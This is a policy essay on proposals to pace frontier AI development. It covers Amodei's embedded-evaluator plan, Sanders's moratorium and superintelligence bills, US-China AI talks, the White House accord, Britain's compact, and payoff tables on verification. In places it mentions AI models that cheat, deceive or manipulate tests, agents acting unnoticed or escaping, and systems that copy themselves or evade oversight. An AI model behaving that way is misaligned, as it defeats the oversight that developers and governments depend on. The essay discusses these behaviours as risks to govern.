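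Amodei thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how that happens. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The 2025 draft treaty says the same problem could take decades to solve, which explains much of why he proposes a slowdown and the treaty proposes a ban.

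His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company kept its safety promises, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. They could notice a more efficient training method or a sudden rise in automated research, both of which an inspector counting chips would miss.

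Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. METR has no such power, and Anthropic invited it in. The evaluators could still embarrass a company by publishing their findings, but that is a limited sanction. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would meet part of Karpf's objection.

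The second step may conflict with competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

For the third step, Amodei proposed graded agreements with China and compared limits on AI with caps on missiles. The comparison suits a slowdown better than a ban, because missile caps let each side keep a large arsenal. But the two sides could count missiles, whereas a limit on the pace of AI would need an agreed measure of progress, and researchers can't yet agree on how fast the compute required for a given ability is falling. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls during any talks, so Chinese negotiators would be discussing a joint limit with a country that was deliberately holding China back.

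### How other AI leaders and Trump responded

Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), he also told employees that the company was considering slowing down. Shortly before, Pachocki had written that no company had solved AI control and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

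Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business xAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky ranked the risks similarly in his 2023 article, but Musk did not call for a treaty or enforcement. SpaceX went on to have the largest AI data centre in the world in November. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too.

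President Trump rejected the plan, saying it would hand China an advantage, and two days after the essay appeared he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The companies had asked for government help with the steps they could not legally or safely take alone, so his refusal left them with voluntary steps. Later that autumn, the White House did endorse outside evaluators in an accord with the industry.

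### The bill to stop new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had already introduced a stricter proposal on 25 March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214. Its opening findings make the case for halting data center construction by quoting AI company leaders Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on the dangers of AI, along with the 2023 call for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

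The bill covers buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership. Such a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. This second test identifies buildings designed for dense, hot AI chips, and applying it doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing.

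Twenty megawatts can power about 20,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Satellites become fairly reliable at spotting data centres at half that size, so the 20-megawatt test would be easy to check. However, it would not cover some clusters far larger than the 16 chips in the 2025 draft agreement, though some of those might still fall under the vaguer first test.

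From the day the bill became law, nobody could build a new AI data centre or upgrade an existing one. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met three conditions and had expressly lifted it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- Future data centres have local consent, union jobs and no subsidies, and they do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment.

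The moratorium would slow AI progress but not stop it, because existing data centres could keep operating and the bill sets no limit on training. It would freeze the American stock of AI hardware, which is most of the world's, but developers would keep finding ways to get more from it. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. If that continues, a cluster of fixed size could, after a year, do work that would previously have needed one ten times larger.

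The export clause is broader than any American control so far. It would require the Commerce Secretary to ban sales to any country without comparable laws of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere. Those laws would have to cover approval of AI products, workers' share of the gains and conditions on data centres, so Britain and Japan would probably lose access along with China. The United States would be demanding laws that it had not yet passed itself. Still, the clause would keep companies from moving their construction abroad and using American chips there.

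The Energy Secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits to owners who didn't comply. The department would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, covering energy, water, noise, wages and financing, but not the number of chips or the size of training runs. Apart from the power figures, these reports would be of little use to an arms inspector. Most of the bill deals with complaints about jobs and electricity prices.

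The Senate sent S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one expires in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a second bill, which deals directly with AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

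The definition is much wider than the name suggests. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government or of humanity. Sanders's press release instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". A court might find some existing models illegal under the summary's wording, and the agency would then have to supervise their destruction.

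A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force it to dissolve. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors describe as similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties are far heavier than the fines in California's law and would probably deter the executives and investors of an American company. They would not reach a developer in another country, so the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence everywhere.

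The summary contains no compute threshold. This avoids setting a fixed number that would go out of date, but it leaves the agency to decide which projects count as "advanced AI development" and must stop. A company starting a large training run could not tell from the summary whether it was committing a crime.

Sanders and Casar called the bill "forthcoming" when they announced it. Together, the two bills would stop far more than the companies had asked for.

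| Proposal | What it asks for | What would slow immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June report | An option to slow or pause, with verification | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for pacing automated AI research | Nothing |
| Amodei's September essay | Slower progress and outside evaluators | Frontier development, by an unstated amount |
| S. 4214 | A halt to building and upgrading AI data centres | Growth of computing power in the United States |
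| Sanders and Casar's bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence | All advanced AI development, until an agency sets rules |

### Whether a slowdown would help China

The most common objection, which Trump shares, is that China could take the lead if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't. The world would then face the same risks, and democratic governments would have less influence. Amodei shares much of this concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

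He proposes slowing China down as well, and supports the three export-control measures in the annual defence bill, which cover chip tracking, chip sales and chipmaking machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

How long American companies could delay without losing their lead over China depends on how one measures that lead. The best Chinese open model was 93 days behind on public tests in early December. If each day of American delay shortened the lead by a full day, a two-week delay would use up 15% of it and a 90-day delay almost all of it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies keep stronger models in reserve, and rivals who train on the answers of American models, as Amodei accuses some of doing, would have less to copy if those models improved more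 slowly. But a lead of a few months is too short for the year or two that Amodei says he wants, so his plan needs either Chinese agreement or much tighter export controls.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead would be worth. A slightly better model would not obviously lead to military dominance, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the American government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Someone who thinks the government might lose control has less reason to care which country builds such an AI first.

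### Whether the companies want rules that favour them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping its industry's rules to suit itself. He said the company was spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. The timing of its 2026 appeals added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before its June report.

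O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied as one of the signatories. He knew some of the others and believed they were sincere, and he suspected that critics looked for hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he argued that a company should not decide how the race is run when it is winning and stands to earn a fortune from it.

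The terms of a law are better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. Outside evaluations and repeated testing cost a large company very little relative to its revenue but could be a heavy burden for a small rival, which supports Sacks's charge. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally ask for the opposite. The Sanders moratorium, which no company requested, might protect incumbents more than Amodei's plan would, because newcomers could not build data centres to compete with the existing ones.

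### Slowing down alone

If the danger is so serious, the companies could stop development without a law. Sanders's office pointed out that all three companies involved in the break-ins had once promised something similar. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and Anthropic had made a comparable commitment in 2023.

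Anthropic replied in June that a company could pause alone immediately but would achieve little, because another would take the lead. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they stopped. This explains why a company would not stop completely, but it is a weaker excuse for the leading company, which has time for a short delay. Anthropic eventually accepted one.

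On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build later ones. He called this a first step towards a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry but did not impose it on Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month. The Straits Times attributed Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

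Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer almost worthless. He supposed that once recursive self-improvement took off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. The waits would then add up to:

6 × 14 = 84 days

At 60 to 90 days each, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei said he needed. These totals overstate the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and that model may be nearly as good.

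Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. During that time, the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. This partly answers Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with the extra time from the 2023 pause. Fixing security flaws makes it harder for agents to escape and for thieves to steal a model, but it doesn't show researchers how to control an AI more capable than they are, which is the problem the longer delay is supposed to solve.

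## What the United States, China and Britain have agreed

Anthropic's 14-day wait does not slow a rival in Beijing, so Amodei's plan eventually depends on governments. By early December 2026, Trump and Xi had discussed AI at each of their three meetings that year. They had agreed to hold regular talks, to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted a limit on chips or training, and Britain's plan for a wider agreement was still a proposal.

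### The Washington summit

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop and govern the technology (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. That probably made agreement easier, but it excluded the main existing restriction on Chinese compute.

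Both governments published the results. China's list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

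The White House used almost the same words but called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the two governments were negotiating over the kind of system Yudkowsky fears. The White House also said that both sides had adopted the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch is harmless in a dialogue, but for a treaty the two governments would have to agree on exactly which systems they were limiting.

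Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, and a 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. By contrast, it was unclear which incidents would count for the AI channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November the US and Chinese governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

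OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing in July, and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. A useful channel would therefore need reporting rules for companies as well as a telephone line. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, such as one government treating an attack by runaway agents as a deliberate act by the other.

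Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing models before release and keeping the technology under human control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would help later negotiators, who will need a common measure of what a model can do. But officials can compare testing methods without allowing inspections of data centres.

China publicly welcomed the dialogue. Xi said in Washington that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). His government afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

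Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected more American restrictions. The US government announced new chip rules three days before the next summit, which must have strengthened that view.

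### The White House accord with AI companies

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it contains four voluntary steps. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

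Trump called the accord "morally binding", said about ten people would watch over it, and expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they may all prefer weak standards, and a company can't easily see inside a rival's laboratory.

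The outside auditors come closest to what an arms inspector does, but they report to the board of the company they audit. Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, but the law requires listed companies to publish their accounts and punishes fraud. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Even under a strict version of the accord, the Chinese government would learn nothing about American training runs unless the auditors shared their findings abroad.

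### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day he said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI," a position that is hard to reconcile with a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

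Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

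The new wording covers more operations but may require less in each. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets chosen by software is "involved", but hardly in control. Checking compliance would mean inspecting another country's military command systems, which neither government is likely to allow. The commitment also does not limit what models companies can train. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

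### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He named the plan and set out its contents on 30 November, a day after a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The letter warned that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

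The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

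The third could become real inspection, depending on who chooses the experts and whether a developer may refuse them entry. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments without their own testers get started. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December.

The guardrails contain no limit on compute. The G20 would be an awkward place to negotiate one, because its declarations are not legally binding and Taiwan, the main chipmaker, is not a member. But the United States and China are members, and the other main producers of high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment are also represented, Japan and South Korea as members and the Netherlands through the European Union.

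Britain has decided to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This avoids putting British companies under rules that their competitors don't have to follow. It also means Burnham is asking other governments to accept checks that Britain has not yet made compulsory.

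### The United Nations and the missing legal duties

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it. Both deal only with non-military uses, and the panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. The following month an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council's ambassadors on the risks of AI, but the briefing created no obligations.

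Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the companies' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The table supports their view that the law is lagging. No government has adopted the strict agreement in its last row, which MIRI drafted in 2025.

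| Step | Binding? | Limits chips or training? | Inspection? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit | No, a political commitment | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | No | Outside auditors, reporting to the company's board | None in law |
| Shenzhen summit | No, a political commitment | No | No | No |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | No | Checks by independent experts, details open | None proposed so far |
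| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| MIRI's 2025 draft | Yes | Both | Yes, at declared and suspected sites | Sanctions, then force |

A treaty would make a promise harder, but not impossible, to abandon. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and a later president could drop the Shenzhen commitments just as quickly. The 1987 missile treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave before leaving in 2019. Whether an agreement lasts therefore depends less on its legal form than on whether both governments still want it after signing.

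### When inspection can make restraint worthwhile

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers or let them race. The table below gives each outcome a score, with higher numbers better. The scores are invented for a case in which both governments think a joint slowdown is best.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
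| United States races | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 points from doing the same and 3 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 points from racing and none from restraint. China faces the same payoffs, so each government does best by matching the other's choice, but has to guess what that choice will be.

Let *p* be the American government's estimate of the chance that China will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when:

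4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3

Without inspections, the United States would have to be at least 67% confident in Chinese restraint. Few American officials are that confident, and Chinese officials have to make the same calculation about American restraint.

Now suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering a secret race early enough for the other side to start again and draw level. A government that restrains itself while its rival cheats now expects 1.8 points (0.9 × 2) instead of zero. The cheat expects 2.1 points (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) instead of 3. The condition becomes:

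4*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*) > 2.1*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.095

The United States would need only about 10% confidence in China's compliance. Even inspectors with a 50% chance of catching a violation would lower the required confidence to 40%, which is a good reason to start with imperfect methods. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because if inspectors discover a violation only after the cheating country has built a decisive lead, the other country still ends up with zero.

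### When a government would rather race

If racing alone is worth 5 points instead of 3, the first table becomes the same prisoner's dilemma that the AI companies face. Knowing what a rival will do doesn't help, because racing scores higher either way. The prospect that the rival will notice and resume racing can deter cheating. With a chance *d* of timely detection, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, which drops below the 4 points from a joint slowdown once *d* exceeds one-third.

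Inspection fails when a government expects to win the race and values winning more than shared safety. In the next table, China's scores are the same as in the first, but the United States prefers both countries racing to both slowing down.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | US 2, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 3, China 2 |

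The United States now scores higher by racing, whatever China does. Perfect inspections would not change that, because if the United States were caught cheating, both countries would race and it would get 3 points, compared with 2 from a slowdown. It would not need to cheat, since it could refuse to sign. China would then race as well, though it would have preferred an agreement. The result would change if other countries imposed a penalty or offered a reward worth more than one point. It would also change if American officials came to think a joint race would probably end with nobody in control, because the score for a joint race would then fall below 2.

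Trump's statements fit the second table better than the first. He told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and he objected that Amodei's plan would help China. But he might say the same things to get better terms if he expected to negotiate, and the summits show that he sees some shared risk. China's preferences are also hard to read from its statements. Because it is behind, it might welcome a pause that stopped the American lead from growing, or reject one that made the lead permanent.

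### A pact that does not rest on trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the United States and China could reach an agreement even though they will never trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from the problem in the first table, that restraint makes sense for a government only if it is confident that its rival is also constrained. Her proposed pact would cover only disasters that neither side wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. It would leave out surveillance, censorship and military use, on which the two governments are unlikely to agree soon.

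Wagman also considers a permanent speed limit unrealistic. The governments would instead agree in advance on warning signs and on which development work must slow or stop when they appear. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in compute use. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better choice.

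This is a much smaller commitment for both governments than a ban on large training runs, since they could keep developing AI until a warning sign appeared. The difficulty is defining the signs. The AI Security Institute's letter gives a possible example. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That is a measurable sign of automated research, but the number comes from OpenAI and depends on how it prices its agents, and a Chinese company could price its own differently. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check such figures within a company, but Wagman points out that they do not tell one government what is happening in the other's country.

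Her approach also needs a penalty that works without trust. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The standards are not based on a treaty, but the task force can publicly list countries that fall short, and banks then treat business with them as risky. A similar list for AI could cut off a small country's access to chips and cloud computing. It would affect China less, because China makes some of its own chips, and would barely affect the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips.
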